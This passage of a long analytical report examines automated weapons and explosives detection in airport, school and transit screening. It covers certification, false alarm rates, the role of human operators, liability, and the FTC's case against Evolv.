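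Explosives detection has a similar problem with new threats. *Automated Threat Recognition For Aviation Security Applications*, a report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, compares a method based on statistics about the target materials with one based on neural networks. The statistical method adapts quickly when the threat changes. Neural networks are more powerful but take longer to adapt because they need much more training data. US guidelines don't allow either method to use the shape of a threat to detect explosives, presumably because a new bomb could have any shape. Software that detects guns and knives depends largely on shape, so it can't be protected against new designs in the same way.

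All the developers in the CASRA survey planned to keep their software fixed while in use, partly because software that kept learning might learn never to give an alarm, since that is nearly always the right answer. They collect feedback from airports, retrain the software and release an update once any necessary recertification is complete. An airport can brief its operators about a new kind of weapon and have them looking for it the same day, though it is uncertain how many they would find. A software update takes longer, and in the meantime the certificate doesn't guarantee that the software will detect the new weapon.

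A few airports had installed APIDS permanently by 2023, but CASRA reports no hit rate or false alarm rate for real passengers' bags at those airports. False alarms, at least, would be easy to count, and developers know some of their causes, such as metal supports in luggage that look like knives.

### Certified scanners that lost part of their approval

In 2024, regulators lost confidence in a certified CT scanner that European airports used for cabin bags. The Commission had approved the scanners because ECAC test reports showed that they met C3, the European standard for detecting explosives in bags with electronics and liquids still inside. Airports that had them could drop the 100 ml limit on liquid containers.

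In April 2024 the Commission suspended the approval of one configuration. In July it restricted all of them, so that from 1 September C3 scanners approved before August could screen liquids only in containers of up to 100 ml. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2108* (2024) says in general terms that technical information, which ECAC states and laboratories had confirmed, showed that the existing configurations needed revision "in order to improve their performance". It called the limit a precaution. Agence Europe's *European Commission applies temporary restrictions on liquid screening at certain EU airports* reported that the measure addressed a temporary technical issue, not a new threat.

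Manufacturers had to revise their machines and submit them for new tests. In *Changes to EU regulation restrict the use of new generation baggage scanners*, the airports' trade association ACI EUROPE complained that the restriction had no timeline or process for lifting it, and called for restoring trust in the certification system.

The EU lifted the 100 ml limit for the Smiths scanner in July 2025 and allowed containers of up to two litres. Other manufacturers were still waiting for tests, so airports with their machines had to keep the old limit. According to ACI EUROPE's statement in Avionews' *Europe’s airports issue stark warning, calling for urgent EU action*, Britain had recertified the same Smiths scanner three months earlier. The association's director general, Olivier Jankovec, told Airport Industry-News that the system was "no longer fit for purpose" and didn't even guarantee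 that countries used the same test methods. Airports had reason to be impatient because they had paid for the scanners and wanted to use them fully, but the European Commission's own rules also suggest a shortage of testing capacity. In 2026 the Commission postponed a deadline for upgrading trace detectors by fifteen months because the laboratories hadn't finished testing the new software.

The case shows that a machine can pass its certification test and still not perform well enough. Either the original tests missed a weakness or the standard was too low, and the Commission hasn't said which. It also hasn't said how long passengers had been carrying large bottles through these scanners before the problem was found. The restriction applied to every manufacturer at once because the approvals were based on the same standard.

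Keeping an image operator would probably not have helped much, because the weakness seems to have concerned liquids, which an operator can't easily tell apart in an image. The regulators reduced the amount of liquid that the scanner could be used to screen, rather than relying on operators.

A similar problem with software for guns and knives would be harder to manage. If the Commission suspended an APIDS approval, somebody would presumably have to view the images again until the developer had a new version approved. The rules allow airports to keep using suspended equipment with "additional compensatory measures", but an airport that had cut its operators to one for every nine lanes would struggle to provide them. It would have to keep enough trained people in reserve, which would reduce the saving, or accept long queues.

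After the liquids case, the Commission tightened one step of the procedure. Under its 2024 text, it could give the EU Stamp to some nationally approved equipment once it had received evidence that the equipment met the standards. Since 2026, it must also validate that evidence.

### Does anyone have to look at the image?

Developers advertise that certification makes alarm-only viewing possible. Smiths Detection writes that its approval "clears the way" for it, and SeeTrue makes much the same claim. EU law does allow it. Where an airport uses explosives detection equipment, the European Commission requires each image to be "viewed by the screener or analysed by automated prohibited items detection (APID) software", so a bag can pass without anyone seeing its image. CASRA, which doesn't sell APIDS, also reads EU law as allowing the software to clear bags without human intervention. The 2025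 and 2026 amendments did not change this rule, which applies to the belongings of both passengers and airport staff.

The wording seems to allow operator-free screening too. A screener has to resolve every APIDS alarm, but the regulation applies that term to all staff who screen and doesn't explicitly require them to use the image. Explosives alarms on newer equipment need an additional screening method. An airport that sent every alarmed bag to a searcher would appear to meet both requirements without anyone viewing images.

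Scanners that meet only the lower standards, C1 and C2, can't screen every bag with its contents left inside. An airport that combines one of these scanners with APIDS must follow the approved procedures for large electronic items and liquids, because the software may otherwise clear a bag that the explosives detection system was not approved to screen. Cabin baggage is also subject to the unpublished provisions of C(2015) 8005, which could further restrict screening without an image operator. Member states may also set stricter rules.

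Most of the duties that the EU's AI Act of 2024 sets for high-risk AI don't apply directly to aviation security equipment, because the Act places it among products that have their own approval systems. But the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes technical rules for security equipment that uses AI. Those requirements include human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

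This probably doesn't create a duty to view every image, since a supervisor who can switch the software off and send bags to operators also has a form of oversight. But a supervisor can't disregard a "pass" for a bag they don't know about, and the Commission may one day have to decide whether supervising the system as a whole is enough. The Commission's 2026 amendment doesn't mention the AI Act.

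US federal law requires government employees to carry out the screening, except at airports where the TSA uses approved private contractors. It doesn't require a person to view every image. Hold bags that raise no alarm already go to the aircraft without an operator seeing the image, as Martz and Crawford describe. The procedure for clearing alarms on the screen is secret.

The American position on cabin bags is less clear. The TSA has tried alarm-only viewing in Nashville, so it evidently considers the practice lawful, at least for a trial. It has also certified SeeTrue's software to detect prohibited items on one CT scanner, but that doesn't necessarily allow bags without alarms to pass unseen. SeeTrue says the software shows its results on the operator's screen, but doesn't say whether the certificate lets operators skip any bags.

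### Who answers for a miss

When an operator clears a bag containing a weapon, the airport can at least identify the decision and the person who made it. The European Commission's 2025 amendment also requires operators of X-ray and explosives detection equipment to pass a standardised image test when they first qualify and at each recertification. The test must cover every category of prohibited item relevant to their work. Operators who fail to recertify within a reasonable time, normally three months, lose the right to do the job.

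If software clears a bag that contains a threat, no image operator has made a mistake. The 2023 text gives the airport or company using the equipment some duties, such as following the approved procedures with C1 and C2 scanners, but it doesn't assign liability for a threat the software missed. The airport would clearly be open to blame if it used an unapproved software version, ignored a fault or skipped its routine tests. If it did everything correctly, the developer would come under scrutiny, and perhaps so would the authorities that approved the product.

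A claim against the developer would be difficult to prove because any certification standard with a required hit rate below 100% accepts some misses. If the pass mark were 80%, software that missed one weapon in five would still meet it, so a single miss would not prove that the software was defective. Victims would need to show that it performed worse than it should have, but the standard they would want to compare it with is secret.

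European product liability law is becoming somewhat more favourable to injured people. A 2024 directive explicitly treats software as a product and lets them claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence, though they still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury. It covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, so the software versions on ECAC's July list largely fall under the older rules, which don't mention software.

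American law protects the sellers more. Under the SAFETY Act of 2002, the Department of Homeland Security can approve anti-terrorism products for liability protection. If an approved product fails to stop a terrorist attack, the Act caps the seller's liability at the amount of insurance the department requires and rules out punitive damages. For some approved products, the seller is also presumed not to be liable at all. Congress wanted companies to develop such products without fear of ruinous liability, but these protections mean that victims may recover little from the company whose software made the decision.

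## Airport systems in which the machine already decides first

Airports let software make the first screening decision long before anyone proposed this for cabin bags. Advocates of removing the image operator cite hold baggage, most of which reaches the aircraft without anyone seeing its image. An operator still views the images of bags that set off an alarm, so hold baggage is a precedent for alarm-only viewing. Body scanners are closer to operator-free screening, since most no longer show staff an image.

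### Three levels for a suitcase

At the first level of US hold screening, a CT scanner images each bag and software looks for explosives. A bag without an alarm goes to the aircraft. At the second level, an operator views the images of alarmed bags and may clear some or all of the objects the software marked. Large airports send these images to a separate "resolution room" (TSA, 2008). By 2008, more than half of US passengers flew from airports with such systems.

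Bags that the operator doesn't clear go to an inspection room, the third level, where an officer looks inside or tests for traces of explosive. If the officer can't clear the bag either, a bomb disposal team takes over, according to the National Research Council. Some bags skip the operator and go straight to the inspection room, for example because the conveyor lost track of them or the scanner captured only part of them. In 2013 the National Academies tried to find out how many bags took this route but couldn't get a figure.

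The operator is there mainly to reduce the number of searches. Searching a hold bag is expensive because the airport has to divert it, open it in a controlled area and get it back to the right flight. The TSA estimated that each percentage point of false alarms cost the government millions of dollars a year.

### The CTX-5000 at San Francisco

The most useful public figures on what the second-level operator adds are for the CTX-5000 SP, a hold-baggage scanner made by InVision. In 1995 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which oversaw airport security before the TSA, began a trial of the scanner in San Francisco, Atlanta and Manila. Testers sent improvised bombs through it in four open tests and one blind test, and measured false alarms on passengers' luggage.

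Because the certification thresholds are secret, the National Academies' *Baseline Characteristics of Explosives-Detection Systems Based on X-ray-Computed Tomography* gives the results as percentages of them. A score of 102% means the hit rate was slightly above the requirement.

| | Hit rate (required minimum = 100%) | False alarm rate (permitted maximum = 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone, laboratory | 106% | 90% |
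| Machine alone, San Francisco | 102% | 150% |
| Machine and operator, San Francisco | 89% | 5% |

At the airport, the machine still met the minimum detection rate for bombs but exceeded the false alarm limit by half. Operators cleared nearly all the false alarms, but they also cleared some bags containing bombs, which brought the detection rate below the minimum. Without operators, the system would have flagged about 15% more bombs and sent 30 times as many harmless bags to search.

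We can calculate the San Francisco operators' performance without knowing the secret thresholds by dividing one row by the other. The operators upheld 87% of true alarms (89/102) and 3% of false ones (5/150), which gives a *d*′ of about 3.0 on alarmed bags. The screeners in the 2022 Swiss experiment had a *d*′ of 1.3 and upheld about half of the true alarms.

The San Francisco operators had some advantages. They could examine CT images and at first spent an average of 50 seconds on each alarm, while cabin screeners have a few seconds. The bombs in the laboratory test included detonators, timers and wires. If the airport bombs did too, they were easier to recognise than the Swiss bombs, which were inside electronic devices.

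Another possible explanation is that operators recognised the test bags instead of the bombs, if those bags looked at all unusual. These were open tests, so the operators presumably knew about them, and the bombs were in test bags while the false alarms came from passengers' luggage. Operators lowered the hit rate in the blind tests at San Francisco and Atlanta too, but the National Academies don't say by how much.

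The sample was also small, at 131. If the required hit rate were 80% (an invented figure), the machine would have flagged 107 bombs and the operators would have cleared 14 of them. From so few cases, the true share of flagged bombs that operators wrongly clear could be from about 8% to 21%.

Resolving alarms also limited the flow of bags. At 50 seconds per alarm, one operator can resolve 72 an hour. The machine screened 245 bags an hour in the laboratory, so a single operator would fall behind if more than 29% of them set off alarms. Operators got faster in later tests, but the trial's main conclusion was that they had to resolve alarms more quickly.

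InVision's next model, the CTX-5500 DS, had two certified modes, and the faster one was less accurate even before an operator was involved. The slower mode screened 264 bags an hour, with 106% of the required hit rate and 60% of the permitted false alarms. The faster one screened 362, but its hit rate only just met the minimum and its false alarms rose to 95% of the limit. It would produce more than twice as many alarms an hour, so an airport already short of operators might gain nothing from the faster mode.

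### What later reviews found

By January 1999 the FAA had installed more than 70 certified scanners. *Bulk Explosives Detection*, a National Academies review of their performance, describes false alarm rates from early 1998 as 125–250% "higher" than the limit. This probably means 125–250% of the limit, or up to two and a half times it, because the review also describes San Francisco's rate as 150% "higher", while its table gives that rate as 150% of the limit.

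The reviewers also criticised how certification counts hits. An alarm on a bag containing a bomb counted as a hit even if something harmless in the bag had set it off. If the airport tests followed the same rule, some of the bombs that operators "lost" were bombs the machine had never detected. An operator who correctly judged the marked object harmless would have cleared the bag, but a searcher opening it might still have found the bomb.

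The reviewers visited three airports and found that nobody was measuring how the scanners performed in use. They recommended that the FAA collect data on hit rates with and without the operator, false alarms, and the time taken to resolve them.

By 2013 US airports had been scanning all hold baggage for a decade, under a law passed after the September 2001 attacks. The National Academies found that the equipment could record false alarms and their causes, but nobody collected or analysed the data comprehensively. They also warned that the large number of false alarms might be causing a cry-wolf effect among screeners.

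False alarms also limit the range of explosives the scanners search for, because adding more would normally produce more false alarms. The National Academies therefore saw a lower false alarm rate as a condition for widening the search. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had reported in 2011 that the TSA had revised its requirements for detecting explosives but was struggling to deploy equipment that met them. Operators can't make up for such a delay, because they never see the bags the machine passes.

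The TSA still plans to have people resolve the alarms. Its *Checked Baggage Roadmap* proposes letting officers do this on screen at a regional level, much as Schiphol pooled its cabin-bag operators.

### Why a cabin bag is a different problem

Hold screening has to find bombs that could go off with nobody near them. Passengers can't reach the hold during the flight, so a gun or knife there can't hurt anyone and a bomb part is of little use. They can reach their cabin bags, so cabin screening must find guns, knives and bomb parts as well as complete bombs.

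The record from hold baggage screening therefore covers only half of the task. *A Benchmark Dataset for Concealed Improvised Explosive Device Detection* points out that recognising guns and knives is a different problem from recognising improvised bombs, so thirty years of experience with explosives detection provides very little evidence about APIDS.

Letting bags that raise no alarm through unviewed is also riskier for cabin baggage than for hold baggage, because the airport gives up a second check for guns and knives as well as bombs.

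Cabin operators also have less time, because a delayed cabin bag holds up its owner and perhaps the lane, while a suitcase can wait in a side area as others pass it. Cabin operators might do as well as those in San Francisco if they also had 50 seconds per image, but that would use up most of the saving in staff. The operator in the earlier example, who could cover nine lanes at seven seconds per image, could cover only one and a third at 50 seconds.

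Cabin bags are easier to search than hold bags because the passenger is there to open the bag and explain what is in it. This favours automation in the cabin, since airports have less need for an operator to clear alarms by looking at the image, which is the step where operators missed bombs in San Francisco.

In the United States, CT scanning has moved from hold bags to cabin bags faster than the procedure of letting the machine decide first. The TSA had installed 1,162 CT scanners at 296 airports by 6 July 2026, according to Afar's *TSA's New Security Scanners Could Mean Stricter Carry-On Size Limits*, which describes officers rotating the images to inspect them from several angles.

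### Body scanners lose their image operators

Most airport body scanners use millimetre waves, which pass through clothing and reflect off the body and anything on it. Early scanners showed an officer a revealing image of the passenger. Governments wanted them because metal detectors can't find explosives, and wanted them more after a man tried to blow up an airliner on 25 December 2009 with a bomb in his underwear. But critics called the scan a "virtual strip search", and privacy and health worries slowed the scanners' introduction, according to ACI World's *Passenger Screening* (2019), a guide from the airports' trade association.

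Manufacturers answered with software that analyses the scan and draws a box on a generic outline figure to show where it found something. If it finds nothing, the screen shows only "OK". The TSA began installing the software in July 2011, and Congress then made it compulsory. GAO's *Advanced Imaging Technology* (2014) reports that every TSA body scanner had it by the extended deadline of June 2013.

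Privacy was the main reason, but the TSA also hoped to work more efficiently. The lane no longer needed anyone to read images, though it still needed three officers: one to help passengers prepare, and a man and a woman to search them.

The outline figure also shortens the search, because the searcher can check the marked area instead of the whole body.

ACI World says first-generation scanners handled 120–240 passengers an hour and newer ones can exceed 350. It attributes the increase to better software, better queuing, and staff and passengers who know the routine, so the increase doesn't measure the effect of removing the operator. The airports that supplied the lower figures also thought the rest of the lane was limiting their scanners' throughput.

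Body scanners are a limited precedent for automated bag screening. A scanner maker told ProPublica that the software looks for objects "that are not supposed to be there". This works for passengers because they can empty their pockets, but bags are meant to hold objects, so bag-screening software has to tell one kind of object from another.

### False alarms in the early trials

Software that flags anything unusual will flag many harmless things. ProPublica's *Sweating Bullets* gathered these results in 2011:

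| Test | Who or what read the scan | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg, 809,000 passengers | Software | 54% |
| Rome and Milan | Software | 23% |
| Paris, over 8,000 passengers | Officers, then software for comparison | Higher with software (figures withheld) |
| Seattle, test images from 1996 | Inexperienced screeners | 31% |
| The same Seattle images in 2000 | Early software | 38.5% on high sensitivity, 17% on low |
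| Manchester, over 2.5 million passengers | Probably officers, using X-ray scanners | Under 5% |

In Hamburg, sweat, buttons and folds in clothing caused most of the false alarms. The manufacturer, L-3, suggested that staff hadn't prepared passengers properly, which the German interior ministry denied. The ministry put the false-alarm rate at 54%. DW's *Technology trashed* reports that sources of the news agency DPA put it at 49%, and that another 15% of passengers really had something in their pockets. The ministry's figure fits better with ProPublica's report that nearly seven in ten passengers had to stop for a further check, since 54% and 15% add up to 69%.

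A rate like Hamburg's would overwhelm the searchers. At 240 passengers an hour, it would lead to 130 needless pat-downs. Two searchers sharing them equally would have less than a minute for each, with no time left for passengers who were carrying something. Germany decided against using the scanners.

The Paris and Seattle tests are the most informative because they compared the false alarm rates of people and software on the same type of scanner. The software did worse in Paris. In Seattle the result depended on how sensitive the software was, and the researchers judged people and software comparable overall. But a screener or a program can have fewer false alarms because it misses more threats, and ProPublica gives no hit rates for either test.

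The Manchester result is weaker evidence for keeping officers than it looks. Sweat was less of a problem for the X-ray scanners used there, because X-rays pass through water more easily than millimetre waves do. ACI World says X-ray scanners couldn't produce the outline figure, which is probably why people read the images at Manchester.

People have an advantage over software in recognizing sweat. Kip Hawley, who ran the TSA until 2009, told ProPublica that trained officers learned what normal sweat patterns looked like and that false alarms never became a serious problem. Software could learn this too, given enough scans. But because of the privacy protests, airport machines didn't save their scans, so developers lacked the data they needed most.

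### What US auditors found after the switch

GAO analysed the TSA's laboratory tests from 2009 to 2012 and found that scanners with the software had a higher false alarm rate than scanners with image operators. With the software, false alarms were more common for passengers who were overweight or wore turbans or wigs.

The TSA told the auditors that the false alarm rate could raise its annual staffing costs, but it hadn't studied by how much. Removing the operator may therefore have shifted some of the work to the searchers instead of eliminating it.

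GAO also compared how well the scanners detected threats with the software and with image operators. This comparison matters most, but the government classified it, so the public report contains only the false alarm results.

The TSA also didn't know how the scanners performed at airports. The scanners logged how many people they scanned, how many alarms they gave and where on the body, but headquarters didn't collect the logs. Even complete logs wouldn't show for certain how many alarms were false, because a searcher who finds nothing may have missed the item.

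The TSA judged the body scanners by laboratory tests that left out the people who resolve the alarms. It had ordered airports to run regular drills with dummy bombs, which could have shown how well those people searched. But about half of the airports with body scanners reported no drills on the scanners in two years.

GAO recommended fixing all this, with mixed results. The TSA cancelled the drills in May 2014, saying they produced no meaningful data. In December 2016 it decided that measuring false alarms at working airports wasn't feasible because of cost and problems of method. It did include officers when it tested the next generation of scanners, as GAO had asked.

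A TSA official later told a House subcommittee that new software had halved false alarms and improved detection, according to Defense Daily's *New Algorithm To Lower False Alarms In Body Scanners Is Effective*. That is probably a real improvement, but the actual false alarm rate is still secret. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG, 2020) recalled that earlier audits had found the scanners' detection performance "diminished".

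### Scanners and self-service lanes in 2026

Newer scanners keep the outline figure. The TSA bought the QPS201, made by the German company Rohde & Schwarz, for airports in World Cup host cities. Passenger Terminal Today reports that it displays only symbolic body graphics (*TSA selects Rohde & Schwarz for passenger screening systems*). The company says that in January 2026 more than 100 were already working at US airports and more than 2,000 worldwide (SecurityInfoWatch, *TSA Selects Rohde & Schwarz Scanners to Upgrade Airport Screening*, 2026).

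Passengers stand between two panels with their arms down, and the scan takes milliseconds. Atlanta had 17 of these scanners and expected 12 more by the end of March. The TSA's Georgia director said adjusting the software over time could reduce false alarms, but gave no rate (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Atlanta hit TSA record in 2025 with 30 million passengers*, 2026).

Germany, which had rejected the Hamburg machines, has since gone further. Frankfurt put a walk-through scanner into regular use in February 2025, after a year's test and with the approval of the federal police (Adams, 2025, *Frankfurt Becomes the World's First Airport to Use Walk-Through Security Scanners*).

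Scanning in milliseconds has a limited advantage, because even at 350 passengers an hour, each person has about ten seconds to step in, be scanned and step out. Passengers probably save more time by not having to stop or raise their arms than they do from the faster scan, and a single false alarm can add more delay than either saves.

Self-service lanes are meant to reduce the work each alarm creates for officers. The TSA opened one in Las Vegas in March 2024 for PreCheck passengers, to test whether travellers could screen themselves with little help (TSA, 2024). Passengers put their things in a bin for the CT scanner, and an officer directs them to a body scanner. A screen there shows them how to stand and marks badly placed limbs in red. If the scanner detects something, the doors open and the passenger puts the item in a bin, then goes through again. The exit doors open only when the system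 has cleared the passenger.

Officers still watch over the self-service lane and open any bag that appears to contain a prohibited item, according to Airport Improvement's *Harry Reid Int'l Tests Self-Service Checkpoint* (2024). The lane mainly reduces pat-downs by letting passengers resolve body-screening alarms themselves.

Passengers can clear an alarm themselves by removing a forgotten phone or set of keys, but not when the alarm is caused by a sweat patch. In the Hamburg figures, only about one alarm in five came from something in a pocket. Self-service screening therefore depends on scanners with much lower false alarm rates than the Hamburg ones, and newer scanners may well have them.

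The TSA expected shorter queues but said it would need up to a year of data to know how much shorter. In February 2026, SlashGear's *5 TSA Security Tech Projects That Could Change Airport Screening* still described the lane as a trial.

Self-service gates that check passengers' identity at Charlotte's airport save about three seconds per passenger, a TSA spokesperson told The Points Guy for *TSA trials 'e-gates' security setup at major East Coast hub* (2026). But the gates replace a document check, and passengers still go through the usual screening.

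### What a clean record can prove

Decades of operation show that airports can run these systems at scale, and that most passengers and governments accept a machine making the first decision. This experience shows much less about how well the systems detect bombs, because very few people try to bring one on board. The three deadliest aircraft bombings of recent decades happened in 1985, 1988 and 2015, according to *Development of Inert, Polymer-Bonded Simulants for Explosives Detection Systems*.

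If a system stops each attack with probability *h*, independently of the others, it stops all of *n* attacks with probability *h*ⁿ. After two attacks, a system that stops 90% has an 81% chance of a clean record, and one that stops only half still has a 25% chance. If no one attacks, both are certain to have a clean record. Showing with 95% confidence that a system stops at least 90% of attacks would take 29 attacks without a failure.

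Scanners may partly explain the lack of attempts, and that would be a benefit. But deterrence depends on what attackers believe about the machine, so a mediocre scanner could deter them just as well.

The record is even less informative for cabin bags, because a knife missed at the checkpoint usually goes unnoticed, whereas a bomb missed in hold screening will probably become known.

False alarm rates can be measured without any attackers, since every harmless passenger adds to the data, but most rates from daily use are secret or unmeasured. Canada and the Netherlands, which had 111 millimetre-wave scanners between them in 2011, told ProPublica that false alarms weren't a problem but declined to say how many there were.

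## Walk-through weapons detectors at schools, stadiums and stations

At an airport, one machine scans the passenger and another scans the bags. Many schools, stadiums and stations now use a gate that checks both at once, while people walk through wearing their coats and carrying their bags. The gate gives a pass signal or marks an area to search, and nobody interprets a sensor image. The best-known maker is the American company Evolv, which says in its product sheet that over three billion people have been screened since 2019 (Evolv, 2026).

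### How a gate judges someone walking past

Evolv's main gate, Express, has upright sensor units on either side of the path. They use low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of objects (Ferguson, 2024, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). A changing magnetic field sets up currents in a metal object, and these currents produce a weaker field that the sensors can measure. Software then classifies the object as more like a weapon or more like an everyday item.

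Ordinary metal detectors rely on the same effect but do much less to tell one object from another, so people have to empty their pockets first. The advantage Evolv advertises therefore depends mostly on the classifier.

If the software detects a possible weapon, a screen shows the person with a coloured box over the suspicious area. Evolv calls this a "Red Box" directed search. The guard can see where to look but not the object.

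Other gates look different but work in much the same way. OpenGate, from the manufacturer CEIA, consists of two portable pillars. CurvePoint, a Pittsburgh company, uses Wi-Fi signals instead, but a Pennsylvania school put its system on hold because it confused school supplies with weapons, according to CBS News' *Hempfield Area School District delays rollout of AI weapon detection system*. (Software that looks for guns in security-camera footage is a separate technology, and it can only find a gun that the camera can see.)

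Evolv also sells an X-ray bag scanner, eXpedite, and tells schools that they don't need trained staff to interpret its images. But WSB-TV's *DeKalb County credits weapon detection system with stopping weapon* describes staff at a school near Atlanta still looking at each bag on a screen. The screen highlights metal in red, while the alarm sounds only for weapon-like shapes.

### The claim of 3,600 people an hour

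Potomac Officers Club reported Evolv's claim that Express can screen 3,600 people an hour, or one a second, which is ten times as many as metal detectors can.

According to a school brochure from Evolv (2026), throughput depends on the venue's sensitivity setting and on how staff resolve alarms. This qualification is important because the slowest stage limits throughput here too. In a trial at Los Angeles stations, guards took about 15 seconds to check each person who set off an alarm, according to LA Metro's *Weapons Detection Systems Pilot Findings* (2025). At that speed, one guard can check about 240 people an hour.

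The table shows what this means at different alarm rates in three places. Two are transit systems that ran trials in 2024. The third is a South Carolina high school where, by Evolv's own figures, the gates cleared 90.7% of people arriving in the morning.

| Place | People who set off an alarm | People an hour with one guard checking | Guards needed for 3,600 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York subway | 4.7% | 3,600 | 0.7 |
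| Byrnes High School | 9.3% | 2,580 | 1.4 |
| Los Angeles, low end | 30% | 800 | 4.5 |
| Los Angeles, high end | 50% | 480 | 7.5 |

At the high end, a gate with one guard would be only a third faster than the metal detectors in Evolv's comparison. And 15 seconds allows a quick look at someone's belongings but is too short to search a full backpack thoroughly.

Few measurements exist from entrances in use. In a case study that Evolv published, the Wyoming Valley West school district screened over 1,000 people in about 30 minutes before a graduation ceremony. The district has four single-lane gates. If it used them all, each handled about 500 people an hour, which is more than 360 but far less than ten times as many. However, the crowd may not have arrived quickly enough to test the gates' limit.

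In the Los Angeles trial, people who set off no alarm took under two seconds each to screen. But to prevent queues at busy Union Station, staff selected only about 30 riders an hour for screening. In a later trial with OpenGate, stations screened 404 to 711 passengers per four-hour shift, or roughly 100 to 180 an hour, Santa Monica Daily Press reported. These figures depend on how many riders came through and how many of them staff chose to stop, so they neither support nor refute Evolv's claim. A fair test would send the same crowd through gates and metal detectors with the same number of guards, and neither Evolv nor the transit agencies have published one.

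### New York and Los Angeles try the gates

In summer 2024, the New York police tried Evolv's gates at 20 subway stations over 30 days. According to their four-sentence summary, reported in ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*, 2,749 scans found 12 knives and no guns, and produced 118 false alarms.

The positive predictive value for knives is 12/(12 + 118), or 9.2%, so about one alarm in 11 led to a knife. None led to a gun, which was the main worry. The rate for knives is far better than the one in 12,000 in the airport example, mainly because people carry knives much more often than bombs.

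Finding no guns in 2,749 scans is weak evidence of how many riders carry one. If the gates caught every gun, the result would mean, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about one screened rider in 900 had one. If they caught only half, the limit would be about one in 460. The police didn't say how many riders refused the search, how long each screening took or how many officers the gates needed. The gates averaged 92 scans a day across the whole trial, too few to test how they perform with a crowd.

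LA Metro tried two kinds of gate between October and December 2024. It doesn't name the vendors, but the Los Angeles Times (2024) identified Evolv's scanners at Union Station. False alarm rates ranged from 30% to 50%. At those rates, New York's scans would have produced 825 to 1,375 false alarms instead of 118.

The gates found no weapons in Los Angeles, by the agency's count. They flagged box cutters and chefs' knives, but staff judged these to be tools. The New York trial counted knives as weapons, and if some of its 12 knives were also tools, its positive predictive value would be lower by the Los Angeles standard. Comparing such trials requires checking what each counted as a weapon.

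The transit authorities in New York and Philadelphia decided not to continue after their trials. LA Metro attributes their decisions to varying effectiveness and problems of scale. Los Angeles went ahead with a 12-month trial of OpenGate. LA Metro's *Improving Access Control* (2025) reports that officers tested the gates every hour by walking through with their service weapons, and that the gates detected the weapon in 199 of 200 tests. With one miss in 200, the true miss rate could still be nearly 3%. This is a good result for police handguns, but it may not carry over to knives or other guns. By September 2025 the trial had found one passenger with a firearm, which was unloaded, and a few blades on each shift, most of them work tools.

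The agency also compared weapons arrests before and during the screening. Norwalk station had three arrests in the year before and none in the 60-day trial. At the earlier rate, we would expect half an arrest in 60 days, so there was about a 60% chance of seeing none even if the gates made no difference.

### Who sets the sensitivity

The difference between the two cities may come partly from what their riders carry, but the sensitivity setting probably matters too. LA Metro explains that higher sensitivity detects smaller weapons but causes more false alarms. The agency chose a setting high enough to detect the smallest firearms and knives above a certain blade length, and accepted the additional false alarms.

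We can use the sensitivity index *d*′, which measures how well a gate distinguishes people carrying knives from harmless people, to estimate how steep the trade-off might be. Suppose a gate flags 98% of knives, an invented hit rate, at a setting where it also flags half of all harmless people. The other rows follow if *d*′ stays the same.

| False alarm rate | Knives flagged out of 100 | Needless searches per 1,000 people |
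|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98 | 500 |
| 30% | 94 | 300 |
| 10% | 78 | 100 |
| 5% | 66 | 50 |

Going from 50% to 30% avoids 200 searches but misses four more knives. Going from 10% to 5% avoids only 50 searches and misses another 12 knives. A venue that lowers the setting until the queue disappears may therefore miss many more knives for a small final gain in speed.

Governments set the minimum hit rate at airports, but the customer chooses it at a school or stadium. Evolv itself points out that there is no universal standard for weapons detection. Its software lets administrators see alert rates and entry flow and change the sensitivity remotely from a phone or computer.

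Administrators see the queue and the false alarms every morning, but they don't see a weapon that got through unless it turns up later. They are naturally tempted to lower the sensitivity until something goes wrong, and then raise it. Schools have raised it after a failure. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, says that in October 2022 a gate failed to detect a seven-inch knife that a student then used to stab another student. School officials raised the sensitivity afterwards, and the false alarm rate reached 50%.

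The people walking through the gates usually learn little about the sensitivity setting. LA Metro told the public that it had chosen a sensitive level, but not which one. Evolv's co-founder Anil Chitkara told Louisville Public Media (2023) that the company tells buyers about gaps in detection confidentially, because "bad people" could exploit them if they were public. That is a good reason not to disclose which items a gate misses, but a weaker one for withholding a school's false alarm rate or its overall score in regular tests. Publishing those figures would help parents judge the system without telling an attacker much.

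### What guards do with so many alarms

Guards have no image to review, but they still decide how carefully to check each alarm. Districts report repeated alarms on spiral notebooks, instrument cases and water bottles (Blad, 2026, *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety*). Some, including Charlotte-Mecklenburg in North Carolina, tell students to hold items such as Chromebooks above their heads as they walk through, so staff can more easily see what sets off the gate. Evolv advised schools to add conveyor belts and divert harmless items by hand. The FTC said this made the system more like a traditional metal detector.

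These habits keep the queue moving, but they bring back some of the work the gate was supposed to remove. They also let a guard clear an alarm by finding a plausible explanation for it. A guard who waves someone on after a glance overrides the detector's alarm, as an image operator does, but without an X-ray image to check.

Frequent false alarms can make guards search less carefully, a cry-wolf effect that an expert quoted by the Dallas Observer also warned about. Raising the sensitivity may therefore catch fewer extra weapons than the table suggests. If a gate flags 94% of knives and guards find 90% of those, they stop about 85 in 100. If it flags 98% but the extra false alarms lower the guards' rate to 80%, they stop about 78. The guards' rates here are invented, and I know of no field trial that measured the real ones.

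The Los Angeles agency says that it handled false alarms with "significantly more security staff" for the second check, and that travel times hardly suffered. The extra staffing is hard to reconcile with Evolv's earlier promise, which the FTC challenged, to cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In Evolv's own case study, Wyoming Valley West reported needing 33% fewer teachers at its entrances.

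### The FTC's case against Evolv

In November 2024 the FTC sued Evolv for deceiving its customers. According to the FTC, the company had claimed that its Express gates would detect all weapons and ignore harmless personal items, and that they were faster, more accurate and cheaper to staff than metal detectors. The complaint alleged that the gates missed weapons in schools while flagging laptops, binders and water bottles. Commissioner Ferguson described the sensitivity setting as the central problem. At average sensitivity the gates allegedly failed to detect guns and knives reliably, and at higher sensitivity a false alarm rate of up to 50% removed much of their advantage over metal detectors.

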